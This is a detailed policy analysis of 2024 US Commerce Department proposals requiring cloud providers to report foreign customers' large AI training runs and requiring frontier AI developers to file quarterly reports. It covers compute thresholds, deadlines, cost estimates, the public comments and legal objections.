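The proposed rule required a provider to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction." A transaction was any transfer of value, whether proposed or completed. It was covered if it was made by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model with abilities that might help in a cyberattack. A transaction that was not covered at first became covered if the parties changed their plans and the new plan met these conditions.

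The phrase "on behalf of" matters for multinational companies. If a Chinese company's California subsidiary rented the servers, the customer would have been a US person, and the provider would have had to report only if the subsidiary was training the model for its parent. The provider might have had no easy way to find that out.

The proposed rule defined a covered model in two layers. First, the model had to meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern," and it had to be able to help with some part of a cyberattack. BIS's examples ranged from finding software vulnerabilities and choosing targets to spreading disinformation. Almost any capable language model can help write a deceptive email, so this layer would have excluded little. The second layer was meant to narrow the definition to models that met technical conditions Commerce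 would publish later in "interpretive rules," which an agency can usually issue without asking for public comment.

BIS therefore proposed a duty to report without setting the threshold that would determine who had to report. It suggested that the conditions might include the amount of computing used to pre-train the model, and promised to update them as technology changed. The proposed rule does not repeat the order's interim test for foreign customers, which required both $10^{26}$ operations and a very large cluster. That test would presumably have applied until Commerce replaced it, since the order had set it.

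The rule's definition of a training run is broad enough to include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. If reporting depended only on the computing used in pre-training, a foreign firm that downloaded a model above the threshold and fine-tuned it for an afternoon on eight chips would arguably trigger a report. The interim test would have avoided this in most cases because it also required training on a huge cluster.

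### What it meant to know

BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from export control rules. A provider knew of a training run if it was certain, or aware of a high probability, that the run was happening or would happen. BIS could infer such awareness if the provider consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The term therefore covered having "reason to know" or "reason to believe."

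Under this standard, a provider would not have had to read its customers' code, but it would have had to report a training run that a customer described in a contract, a sales meeting or a request for technical help. Usage records are less clear evidence, because the same chip-hours can go into training a model or answering users' questions. BIS did not propose any warning signs that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, but it asked the public which ones, if any, should.

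Two other passages suggested that providers would need to monitor more actively. In its discussion of penalties, BIS wrote that a provider would violate the rule by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a provider that was merely careless. The annual certification form would have required providers to describe their tools for detecting large training runs. Unless it was exempt, a provider with no such tools would have had to disclose that to its regulator every year.

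BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the first, the ordinary case, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions.

In the second, an American company buys a stake in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model, the investment is a covered transaction, and the investor would have to report it even if the foreign company had not yet rented any chips. This closed a gap, since a large cloud company could otherwise have supplied a foreign AI developer without selling it anything.

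In the third example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. The original plan falls short of the technical conditions, but after training starts, the company changes the procedure or learns something new about the model's abilities, and so has reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction then becomes covered. A hired developer works on the model every day and could notice this, but a provider that only rents out machines would rarely learn what a partly trained model could do.

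In the last example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment it keeps in someone else's building. The American company, not the building's owner, has to report. Section 7.308 places the duty to report only on cloud providers, but BIS did not describe the American company in either of the last two examples as one. BIS seems to have assumed that a company training models for others was also selling them computing.

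### What went into a report and when

The preamble describes the report as the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, which is roughly the minimum that Biden's order had set. The regulation required much more:

- the customer's name, address, payment details, contact details, login records and ultimate owners;
- the estimated number of operations in the run;
- the expected start and end dates;
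- information on training practices;
- the policies that protected the trained model's weights;
- any security breach or insider incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other damage of major concern.

The item on training practices includes the phrase "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators." The words seem to be in the wrong order. BIS probably wanted to know the make of the chip, though Arnold & Porter took the phrase to mean the name of the AI model.

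A provider had to file a report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction or of learning about one. If a foreign reseller made the sale, the reseller had 15 days to report to the American provider, and the provider had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then ask for any other information relevant to national security, and the provider had 15 days to answer. The provider also had 15 days to correct a report after learning of a mistake. Whoever filed a report had to certify that it was true, correct and complete.

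A provider also had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its foreign resellers complied. If it found evidence that a reseller had failed to report, it had to notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it had complied or corrected the failure. If further evidence showed that the failure continued, the provider had to suspend service to the reseller until it received adequate assurances.

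### A sale through a foreign reseller

Suppose that the rule is in force with the order's interim threshold. A Malaysian company wants to train a language model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It goes to a reseller in Singapore that has an account with an American provider, and asks for 110,000 H100 chips in one data center. At 16-bit precision the cluster can do about $1.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second, just above the interim threshold for clusters. At 40 percent utilization the run takes

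$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{26}}{0.4 \times 1.09 \times 10^{20}} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 32 \text{ days}.$$

That comes to about 84 million chip-hours, or $168 million at $2 an hour.

Before opening the account, the reseller collects the company's details and looks into its owners. The founder holds 60 percent and a Dutch investor 25 percent, so the reseller verifies both. Ten employees share the other 15 percent, and none of them has substantial control, so the reseller leaves them out. The American provider does not deal with the customer, but it has the reseller's identification program on file and has certified it to Commerce.

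The Malaysian company signs the contract on March 1, and the contract describes the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The company signs. The reseller knows about the planned run, so its 15 days begin. |
| March 16 | Last day for the reseller to report to the American provider |
| March 31 | Last day for the provider to send the report to Commerce |
| May 1 | Training starts |
| June 2 | Training ends |

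The provider may have to act sooner. The reseller is also a foreign person, and its request for 110,000 connected chips could lead to a large training run. If the reseller explains the purpose when it orders the chips, the provider arguably has knowledge of a covered transaction between itself and the reseller and owes Commerce a report within 15 days.

The reseller can fill in the name, owners and payment details from its own files and calculate the number of operations from the contract. It has to ask the Malaysian company how it protects its model weights and whether anyone has stolen its source code in the past four years. The rule didn't require the company to answer. The reseller could require answers in the contract, but it would still have no good way to check a denial.

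With these dates, Commerce has the report a month before training starts, but only because the customer chose to wait. Section 7.308 did not require a pause, so the customer could have started training on March 2 and finished on April 3, three days after the report was due.

Even with a month's notice, Commerce could not easily have stopped the run. It could ask follow-up questions or recommend precautions to the provider, but it needed evidence of hacking to impose a special measure, and the regulation would then have given the provider 180 days to comply. The rule also let Commerce send a provider's transactions for review under a separate process, based on a 2019 order, that could end in a prohibition. That process probably could not have blocked the rental of servers to a Malaysian company, because Commerce had created it to protect American systems from technology linked to foreign adversaries.

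If the customer lied, the American provider's deadline could also pass before anyone else knew there was something to report. Suppose the Malaysian company takes a one-year lease on March 1 and claims it will run a chatbot, but intends from the start to train the model. The reseller finds out on June 10. Its 15 days run from that discovery, so its deadline is June 25. The American provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its deadline was March 31. This looks like a drafting mistake, and BIS could have fixed it in a final rule by counting from the date of knowledge.

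If the reseller refused to report at all, the provider would eventually have had to suspend its whole account, and the reseller's other customers would have lost their servers too. For a company that resells American cloud services, that is probably a greater threat than a fine, and it would have given the rule some force over foreign firms that Commerce could not easily take to court.

### Penalties

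The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind both orders, set the penalties. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For large AI training runs, the second limit is much higher. In the Malaysian case, it could have reached about $336 million for a single missing report. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, mentioned only the $250,000 limit in its comments, which understated its members' risk.

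Anyone who willfully broke the rule faced a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. Knowingly giving the government false information carried a separate penalty of up to five years in prison. BIS expected to use civil penalties for most unintentional violations. A company notified of a civil penalty had 30 days to object, and the Secretary then had 30 days to decide.

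### The cost estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower estimate includes only a core group of cloud providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classes as telecommunications resellers, although BIS acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. The i2Coalition called the lower estimate implausibly small and thought BIS had used the wrong census category.

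BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It spread one-time costs over ten years at discount rates of 7 percent and 3 percent, and the published range runs from the low total at 3 percent to the high total at 7 percent. Mixing the rates makes little difference. At 7 percent, the costs break down as follows.

| Activity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
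| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating identification programs | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Handling resellers' paperwork and training reports | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Reading the rule, writing programs and instructing resellers | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171.7 million** |

The first two rows make up 84 percent of the high estimate. Training reports are a small part of the cost in either column.

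The low estimate is hard to believe. BIS assumed that 20 of the 25 core providers would need to do the work and that each would open 100 accounts covered by the rule every year. That makes 2,000 new foreign accounts a year among providers that include the four companies BIS described as dominating the market. The high estimate assumes 1,000 such accounts for each of the 1,837 firms, which is probably far too many for a small telephone reseller and too few for Amazon. BIS lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

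BIS made an arithmetic error in its estimate of the government's own costs. It multiplied 500 notifications by two employees, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour, and gave the result as $409,200. The correct product is $1,023,000. The published figure equals 4,000 hours of work at that rate, or about two people working for a year.

BIS estimated that a provider would take 20 minutes on average to report a training run, the same time it allowed for verifying an ordinary customer's identity. That is reasonable for the report described in the preamble, which would only have required copying a name, an address and a payment record into a form. But the regulation would also have required an estimate of the run's operations, the customer's security policies and four years of its security incidents. A provider would have had to write to the customer and wait for an answer, and a careful provider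 would have had a lawyer read the report before anyone certified it as complete. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of trade associations told Commerce that providers do not readily have information on customers' training or cybersecurity practices.

BIS's other figures also suggest that 20 minutes was too low. In its cost tables, BIS allowed each affected provider 28 to 80 hours a year of managers' and lawyers' time to handle reports from and about foreign resellers and customers. Those hours include the resellers' identification programs, so they don't directly contradict the 20 minutes. For the quarterly reporting rule later in 2024, BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year across about 15 companies, according to CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). That is about 83 hours per quarterly report, or 250 times the 20-minute estimate.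 The quarterly reports would have covered more, including safety tests, but not enough to explain a difference that large.

The extra hours would not have cost providers much. At the $157 an hour that BIS allowed for a lawyer, 100 hours would cost $15,700, while the contract in the Malaysian case was worth $168 million. Few foreign customers would have needed a report at first, because no known model had reached $10^{26}$ operations when Biden signed the order. The low estimate is more worrying because it suggests that BIS had not worked out how a provider would obtain the answers, since extra staff time would not help if the customer refused to give them.

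## Spring 2024: what commenters said about the cloud customer rule

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. The law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), counts 522 submissions, compared with 21 for the 2021 notice. Technology trade associations mostly opposed the rule. NetChoice (2024), for example, shared the aim of countering foreign hackers but warned that the rule could stifle AI innovation. Civil-liberties groups, security experts and AI-policy researchers also commented. Even the rule's supporters wanted BIS to change the part about AI training.

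The industry had already been fighting identity checks. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, officials fought to keep the checks in the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, and executives at Amazon and other large companies kept objecting afterward. In September 2023, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American servers and might cause friction with allies. Most of the trade associations cited the committee's report.

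### What providers can see

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told BIS that providers don't have the information on training practices and security that section 7.308 required, and that customers consider it too sensitive to share. BSA (2024), a software association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, added that contracts and some foreign laws strictly limit what providers may look at. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, or i2Coalition, said its members also lacked staff who could judge whether a customer's software met BIS's technical conditions.

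The knowledge requirement partly addresses this, since a provider with no reason to suspect a training run would not have had to report one. But the requirement also covered training runs that a provider should have realized were happening, and the i2Coalition said its members had no way to monitor customers' workloads.

The i2Coalition wanted BIS to let providers rely on a customer's own certification about its model. It cited a federal rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from their program suppliers, unless a distributor knows or should know that one is false. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their computing directly to the US government and that providers only check that they had reported. A customer could lie under either scheme, but under BSA's it could not simply stay silent, because the provider would know when the customer's usage passed the threshold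 and could ask for proof of the report.

### How much "could result in" covers

The proposed rule covered any transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a large model that might help with hacking. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing could lead to such a model eventually, so providers would have to question nearly every customer. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), or CDT, a civil-liberties group, noted that BIS's examples of hacking included disinformation, so a model that could only generate text or images might qualify. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought any model that could write code might qualify too.

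The knowledge requirement protected providers less than it seems to, because they only had to know of a transaction that *could* lead to training. Read strictly, that includes any rental of enough chips. SIIA wanted BIS to delete "could" and to exclude fine-tuning. Deleting "could" might have deprived the government of advance notice, since a contract signed in March for a run in May doesn't result in training until May. BIS could have avoided both problems by covering runs that the customer planned or had started.

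Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, proposed the most exact test. Providers would report a foreign customer that used a set amount of computing, such as $10^{26}$ operations, to train a model within a limited period, such as three months, on advanced chips that already required export controls. The time limit would keep out customers who passed the threshold only after years of other work. With chips that can do $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, a customer would need

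$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

That is about a third of the 100,000 chips in the order's interim test for foreign customers, so the Chamber's proposal was stricter than the government's in this respect. A foreign customer with 50,000 chips would reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 58 days and would be covered by the Chamber's test but not the interim test. A customer with 30,000 chips would take about 96 days and would be covered by neither.

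The Chamber's test still depended on whether the customer was training a model, which providers say they can't see. BSA also favored a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but acknowledged that this threshold would cover some customers who weren't training anything and miss powerful smaller models.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) called computing power a weak indicator of risk but conceded that nobody had a better benchmark. Its evidence was poor because it cited a glossary entry about operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the total computing used to train a model.

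Feldgoise and Dohmen also favored a compute threshold, but warned that developers might split their work among several providers to stay below it. They questioned why BIS wanted to monitor training at all. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, so a hacker did not need to train one. They suggested that BIS might do better to look for dangerous models already running on rented servers, if that was technically possible. They also asked BIS to name any threats it had in mind other than hacking.

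In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), the Center for AI Policy proposed requiring reports on foreign customers whose rented computing was likely to make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It cited Executive Order 12938, which had declared a separate national emergency over the spread of such weapons, as legal authority. This would have given BIS a way to cover foreign customers' biological models, because Biden's order had not applied its lower threshold for such models to foreign customers.

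### Which countries to cover

The proposed rule applied to Canadian customers as well as Chinese ones. Voci asked BIS to limit the AI reports to countries of concern. The Chamber wanted the same limit for identity checks, or at least exemptions for NATO members and other close security and trade partners. The joint letter that CCIA published for eleven trade associations also asked BIS to consider limiting the AI reports. Some of the concern about allies came from their own businesses, as the letter's signatories included associations representing Japanese electronics companies and German industry.

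Limiting the identity checks to customers from certain countries would have created a large gap. A Chinese developer can rent servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, and a provider that doesn't check Singaporean customers won't find out who owns the subsidiary. Limiting only the AI reports would have been more workable, as long as providers still checked who owned their customers from other countries.

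Feldgoise and Dohmen also worried about alienating allies, but they wanted allied governments to adopt similar rules instead of being exempt from the American one. They advised BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until it had persuaded those governments to do so. BSA proposed that developers report to their home governments, which would share the information with the US. For example, a French company training a model on Amazon's machines would report to the French government. The US would then depend on other governments for information it could otherwise require from Amazon.

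### Whether identity checks would work

Commenters had argued since 2021 that hackers would give false names, and in 2024 they had more examples. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks behind hijacked routers and other devices. Voci wrote that attackers increasingly used stolen credentials, which made them look like legitimate American users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicted that identity checks would only inconvenience sophisticated state hackers. A hacker could pay an American to open the account, or invent an American identity and sign up from a US internet address.

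That last trick would have worked under one of the i2Coalition's proposals, which would have let providers treat anyone who signed up from a US internet address as a US person.

The industry based its cost estimates on comparisons with banks. SIIA reported that American banks spent $25 billion on customer checks in 2019, or 5.2 percent of their revenue. Applying that percentage to the US cloud infrastructure industry's $48.6 billion in revenue gave $2.5 billion a year, about 15 times BIS's highest estimate. The i2Coalition cited a survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, while BIS had assumed $39. BIS's high estimate includes 1,837 companies that each check 1,000 new accounts a year. If each check cost as much as the banks' reviews, the total would be $919 million to $8.3 billion, compared with BIS's $71.5 million.

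Banks probably do more in a review than BIS was asking cloud providers to do, so these figures are likely too high. Still, $39 would cover little investigation of a foreign company's owners. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up its identification program.

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the checks as a first step, though they accepted that the checks would not stop every attacker. They wanted BIS to refine the requirements with providers and build an online system that could later handle AI reports. The i2Coalition correctly replied that BIS had no evidence that the checks would reduce abuse. But the advisory committee that reached the opposite conclusion did not have much evidence either. It said nobody had briefed it on a rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers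 from domestic ones.

The i2Coalition also pointed out that a criminal could do the same damage with a cheap used computer and open Wi-Fi. That argument does not apply to large training runs, which require tens of thousands of chips running for months. Someone using stolen credentials for such a run would have to go that long without the account holder noticing the bill.

The Center for AI Policy thought the rule's main weakness was enforcement, because BIS would mostly examine providers' written procedures and seldom find out whether anyone followed them. The center proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year. Those cases could also have given BIS some of the missing evidence on whether the checks worked.

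### Customers who might leave

Amazon Web Services told BIS that the rule could drive customers to foreign cloud companies or to less secure on-premises machines, according to *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft asked BIS to collect less data and remove requirements the company considered "burdensome and ineffective," according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

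In *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security*, the US-China Business Council expected Huawei and Alibaba to benefit, especially in emerging markets, where customers worry less about foreign governments collecting data. SIIA added that hackers would also move to companies that might have less experience detecting abuse and be less willing to help American investigators.

Neither the council nor BSA estimated how many customers would leave. Some could have avoided the rule without leaving an American company, because it did not apply to American providers' foreign subsidiaries. That would have reduced the loss of business, but it also made reports easy to avoid. Feldgoise and Dohmen saw the risk of losing customers as another reason to delay the AI reports until allies had similar rules.

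### Privacy and the Stored Communications Act

Trade associations and civil-liberties groups both raised a serious legal objection based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally forbids companies that provide computing or storage to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. BSA explained that the government needs a subpoena for names, addresses and payment details, a court order for most other records, and a warrant for the contents of communications. Section 7.308 required providers to send in customer details without any of these. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) noted that BIS had not explained how to reconcile its rule with the Act.

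CDT pointed out that the Act's emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not automatically meet that standard. CDT also argued that IEEPA's general powers could not override the Act's specific protections.

Providers may disclose records if the customer consents, so BIS might have asked providers to include consent in their customer contracts. CDT said the consent exception did not apply but did not discuss consent by contract. A court might not accept consent that the government had effectively forced customers to give. BSA's plan for customers to report on themselves would largely have avoided the problem.

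CDT wanted BIS to drop the AI reports or limit them to providers outside the Act. It said the government could still use subpoenas in criminal investigations and national security letters in cases of terrorism or espionage. Those tools work when investigators already have a suspect, but they are much less useful for the reports' purpose of discovering which foreign companies are training large models.

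SIIA and CTA also argued that logging customers' internet addresses might amount to operating a "pen register." This is a surveillance device that records who is communicating with whom, and using one normally requires a court order. The argument is less convincing, because providers already record the addresses their customers log in from.

Commenters also raised privacy concerns about the identity checks. CDT noted that a driver's license does not prove that someone is a US person, since foreign visitors can get one. Providers would therefore ask Americans for passports or green cards, and many would keep copies in case of an audit. CDT wanted BIS to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them. The i2Coalition worried that people living under repressive governments who rely on American services for privacy might lose access if they could not or would not identify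 themselves.

BSA wanted to cut the period for keeping records from two years to at most 90 days. This would have fit better with European privacy law, which limits how much personal data companies keep. But investigators who traced an attack to an account closed four months earlier might have found no records.

SIIA warned that the AI reports could also endanger the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a recent agreement that lets companies transfer personal data across the Atlantic. The EU's highest court had struck down the previous agreement. CTA expected other governments to copy the American rule and demand confidential information about US companies' models.

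The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) was dated a day after the deadline. It argued, citing no cases, that requiring providers to notify law enforcement without a judge's order or suspicion of a crime violated the Fourth Amendment.

### The exemption

The industry liked the exemption for providers with an approved anti-abuse program more than anything else in the rule, but complained that nobody could rely on getting or keeping it. CCIA objected that BIS had set no deadline for decisions and no appeals process, and could revoke an exemption at any time. The i2Coalition pointed out that a program had to consider suspicious identity documents as a warning sign, although much of the reason to seek an exemption was to avoid collecting identity documents.

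BSA proposed automatically exempting providers that met recognized standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. Voci wanted providers that needed identity checks to have at least two years to set them up after BIS's decision. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to reverse the rule's presumption by making programs against abuse the normal route and identity checks the alternative. It also wanted BIS to pause the deadline for identity checks while a provider was trying in good faith to build such a program. The institute was studying these programs with the Cyber Threat Alliance, which had signed the trade associations' joint letter, so its views were not entirely independent of the industry's.

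BIS could have granted many of these requests with little downside. It needed some power to revoke exemptions, because threats change and a provider's program can deteriorate, but it could have given providers notice and time to fix problems first. These changes would not have settled the dispute over AI training, because the exemption did not cover reports on AI training.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

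CCIA and the i2Coalition argued that BIS was exceeding its powers under IEEPA, because making providers check Americans in order to find foreign customers amounted to regulating purely domestic sales. They also cited a provision that bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the exchange of information across borders. The rule covered services such as proxies and domain name resolution, which help move information around the internet.

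BIS could have replied that regulating foreign customers requires asking customers whether they are American. It could have weakened the second argument by removing such services from the rule, as CTA requested. Both arguments are weak objections to section 7.308, which concerned foreign customers renting machines to train AI.

The i2Coalition raised an objection more relevant to AI, which was that BIS should not set the technical conditions for reportable models in "interpretive rules". It argued that an agency may use such rules to explain an existing duty but not to create a new one, and that courts do not let agencies avoid this limit by "interpreting" terms too vague to mean anything. This was probably right, since the conditions would have decided which companies had to report. BIS could have put a threshold in the final rule or proposed the conditions separately for comment.

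### The changes with the most support

Many commenters wanted BIS to put the hacking and AI requirements in separate rules. SIIA's reason was that government and industry had already discussed identity checks at length but had barely discussed the AI reports.

BSA saw the 2021 order as a measure against people who misuse rented servers, and the 2023 order as mostly concerning legitimate customers who train AI models. It thought security programs would work better against hackers than broad identity checks. For AI, it wrote that customer checks "can play an important role" if they focused on the most capable models. It did not support section 7.308 as drafted, and it wanted BIS to remove the criminal penalties. But unlike many of the other trade associations, it accepted the principle of using customer checks to learn about advanced AI training.

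Feldgoise and Dohmen also wanted the two parts to proceed separately, but in their plan the general identity checks would come first.

| Proposed change | Who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Separate the hacking and AI rules | CCIA joint letter, BSA, Voci for the Chamber, SIIA, Consumer Technology Association |
| Resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act | CCIA joint letter, BSA, Center for Democracy & Technology, Voci, SIIA, Consumer Technology Association, US-China Business Council, Global Network Initiative |
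| Make the exemption clearer or easier to get | CCIA joint letter, CCIA, BSA, Voci, Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Institute for Security and Technology, US-China Business Council |
| Set a compute threshold for AI reports | BSA, Voci, Feldgoise and Dohmen |
| Limit AI reports to countries of concern | CCIA joint letter, Voci |
| Develop matching AI reporting rules with allies | BSA, Feldgoise and Dohmen |

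When the comment period closed, Akin still expected BIS to issue a final rule with new duties for cloud providers, but did not know whether BIS would narrow it.

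## 2024: the mandatory survey, the proposed quarterly reports and the dispute over legal authority

Biden's order had also given Commerce until January 28, 2024, to require American AI developers to report on their own activities. Commerce did this through a mandatory survey rather than a new rule. BIS issued the survey on January 26, the day it filed the cloud customer rule, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models with dangerous abilities. In September, BIS proposed requiring regular reports.

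### The January survey

BIS could act quickly because it already surveyed American industries under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president obtain information needed to carry out the Act. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to BIS.

BIS described its usual surveys in the notice that proposed the quarterly reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It conducts them for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, partly to find out where American manufacturing is losing capacity. Most questions concern employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. Some surveys add a few questions specific to one industry.

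The notice does not name the companies that received the AI survey or give any of their answers. In the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called it a "pilot survey" and also gave no results. The DPA generally forbids the government to publish what companies submit under section 705, which may explain these omissions.

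The best clues to the questions come from the software trade association SIIA (2024), which used its October comments on the quarterly reporting rule to ask BIS to revise the questionnaire. Its requests imply that BIS had asked which benchmarks a company used to measure general performance, how it tested for dangerous capabilities, when it would "pause" development or deployment, and what part outside evaluators played in its decisions. SIIA replied that outside evaluators usually can't decide whether a model is fit for release, and that choosing the right safeguards often matters more than pausing. It also asked for room for longer explanations, which suggests that the form relied on fixed choices.

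SIIA also said that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did not agree on principles for counting training compute until after the January survey. If BIS asked for training compute in January, companies may have counted it in different ways.

Eight months after the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The range was wide even though BIS had required the companies most likely to exceed the thresholds to answer the survey. BIS may have been keeping their answers confidential, or it may have known less about clusters than about models, since it described the survey as going to model developers. BIS cited Epoch AI's public list of large models, not its own survey, for its statement that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use."

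### Who would have had to report

The proposed quarterly reporting rule would apply to US persons, defined as in the cloud customer rule. Universities and research centers would count as companies. A US person would have to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set size, or if it planned to do either within six months.

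The rule would not have covered foreign developers that trained on American machines. If a French company had rented a very large cluster from Amazon, Amazon would have had to report the cluster but not the company's training run. Only the cloud customer rule, which was still unfinished, would have required a report on the run.

The rule also had a less obvious gap in its coverage of existing clusters. Biden's order covered anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, while the rule's text covered "coming into possession" of one. A company that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect, and planned no other, could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS probably did not intend this, because it wrote elsewhere in the notice that companies that had already developed large clusters would have to submit information.

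### The reporting calendar

Companies would have emailed their notices to BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each listing the activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions. Companies would have had 30 days to answer them, and 14 days to submit a better answer if BIS found one incomplete. They would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, though they could have asked for more time.

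Suppose the rule is in force and a developer decides on March 1 to start a run on June 1. Its 100,000 chips can reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days, as in the earlier calculation. The developer notifies BIS on April 15. If BIS sends questions on May 1, the answers are due on May 31, the day before training starts. If BIS takes until June 10 to decide that an answer is incomplete, the developer has until June 24 to correct it, and the run passes the threshold about six days later. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send questions and gave it no power to make the developer wait for them.

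A developer that decided on the same run on April 16 would not have had to notify BIS until July 15. It could have started on May 1 and passed the threshold on May 30. In practice, few companies could arrange to use 100,000 chips in two weeks, so some kind of plan would almost always have existed by the earlier date. The notification date therefore depended largely on what counted as a plan. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to define the word, because a start-up might have an early internal proposal, or a plan it could not afford to carry out. BIS could have defined a plan by a fixed event, such as signing a contract for the chips or approving the budget.

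A company that had filed a notice and then had no further activities to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. If its last notice was in April 2025, for example, it would have sent confirmations from July 2025 to January 2027. The confirmations would have let BIS distinguish a company that had stopped large-scale training from one that had stopped reporting.

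### How the thresholds changed

BIS kept the order's main numbers but changed several of the conditions around them.

| | Order's interim thresholds | Quarterly reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than $10^{23}$ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | $10^{20}$ operations per second | More than $10^{20}$ operations per second, without sparsity |
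| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data center | No such condition |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not specified | Two operations |

Whether a company had to report could depend on the last row. Training consists largely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total, and some people count the two steps as one operation. Training the model in the earlier example, with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, takes $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations if the steps are counted separately, but only $6 \times 10^{25}$, which is below the threshold, if they are counted as one.

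BIS excluded sparsity, which ruled out the highest speed on Nvidia's data sheet. At that speed, about 25,000 H100 chips would have made a reportable cluster. BIS did not say whether to use the speed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the minimum for a reportable cluster could have been roughly 51,000 or 101,000 H100s.

Dropping the single-data-center condition closed a loophole. For example, a company might have owned two neighboring buildings joined by 400 Gbit/s links, each housing 60,000 chips capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip. Neither building alone would have met the order's cluster threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second. Together they could perform $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, so under BIS's version the company would probably have had to report them as one cluster. However, the text still required the machines to be connected by "data center networking," which a company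 might have read as networking inside one data center.

The higher networking speed, by contrast, narrowed the set of clusters covered. A cluster connected at 200 Gbit/s met the order's networking condition but not BIS's, however many chips it had. In the notice, BIS gave no reason for the change.

BIS wrote that it intended the reports to apply to dual-use foundation models, but the proposed duty to notify covered "any AI model training run" above $10^{26}$ operations, regardless of whether the model was general or dangerous. A company training a weather model above that threshold would have had to notify BIS, even though most of BIS's planned questions concerned dual-use models. The compute threshold would have been easier to apply than a test of danger, and it would have prevented a company from avoiding a notice by declaring its model harmless.

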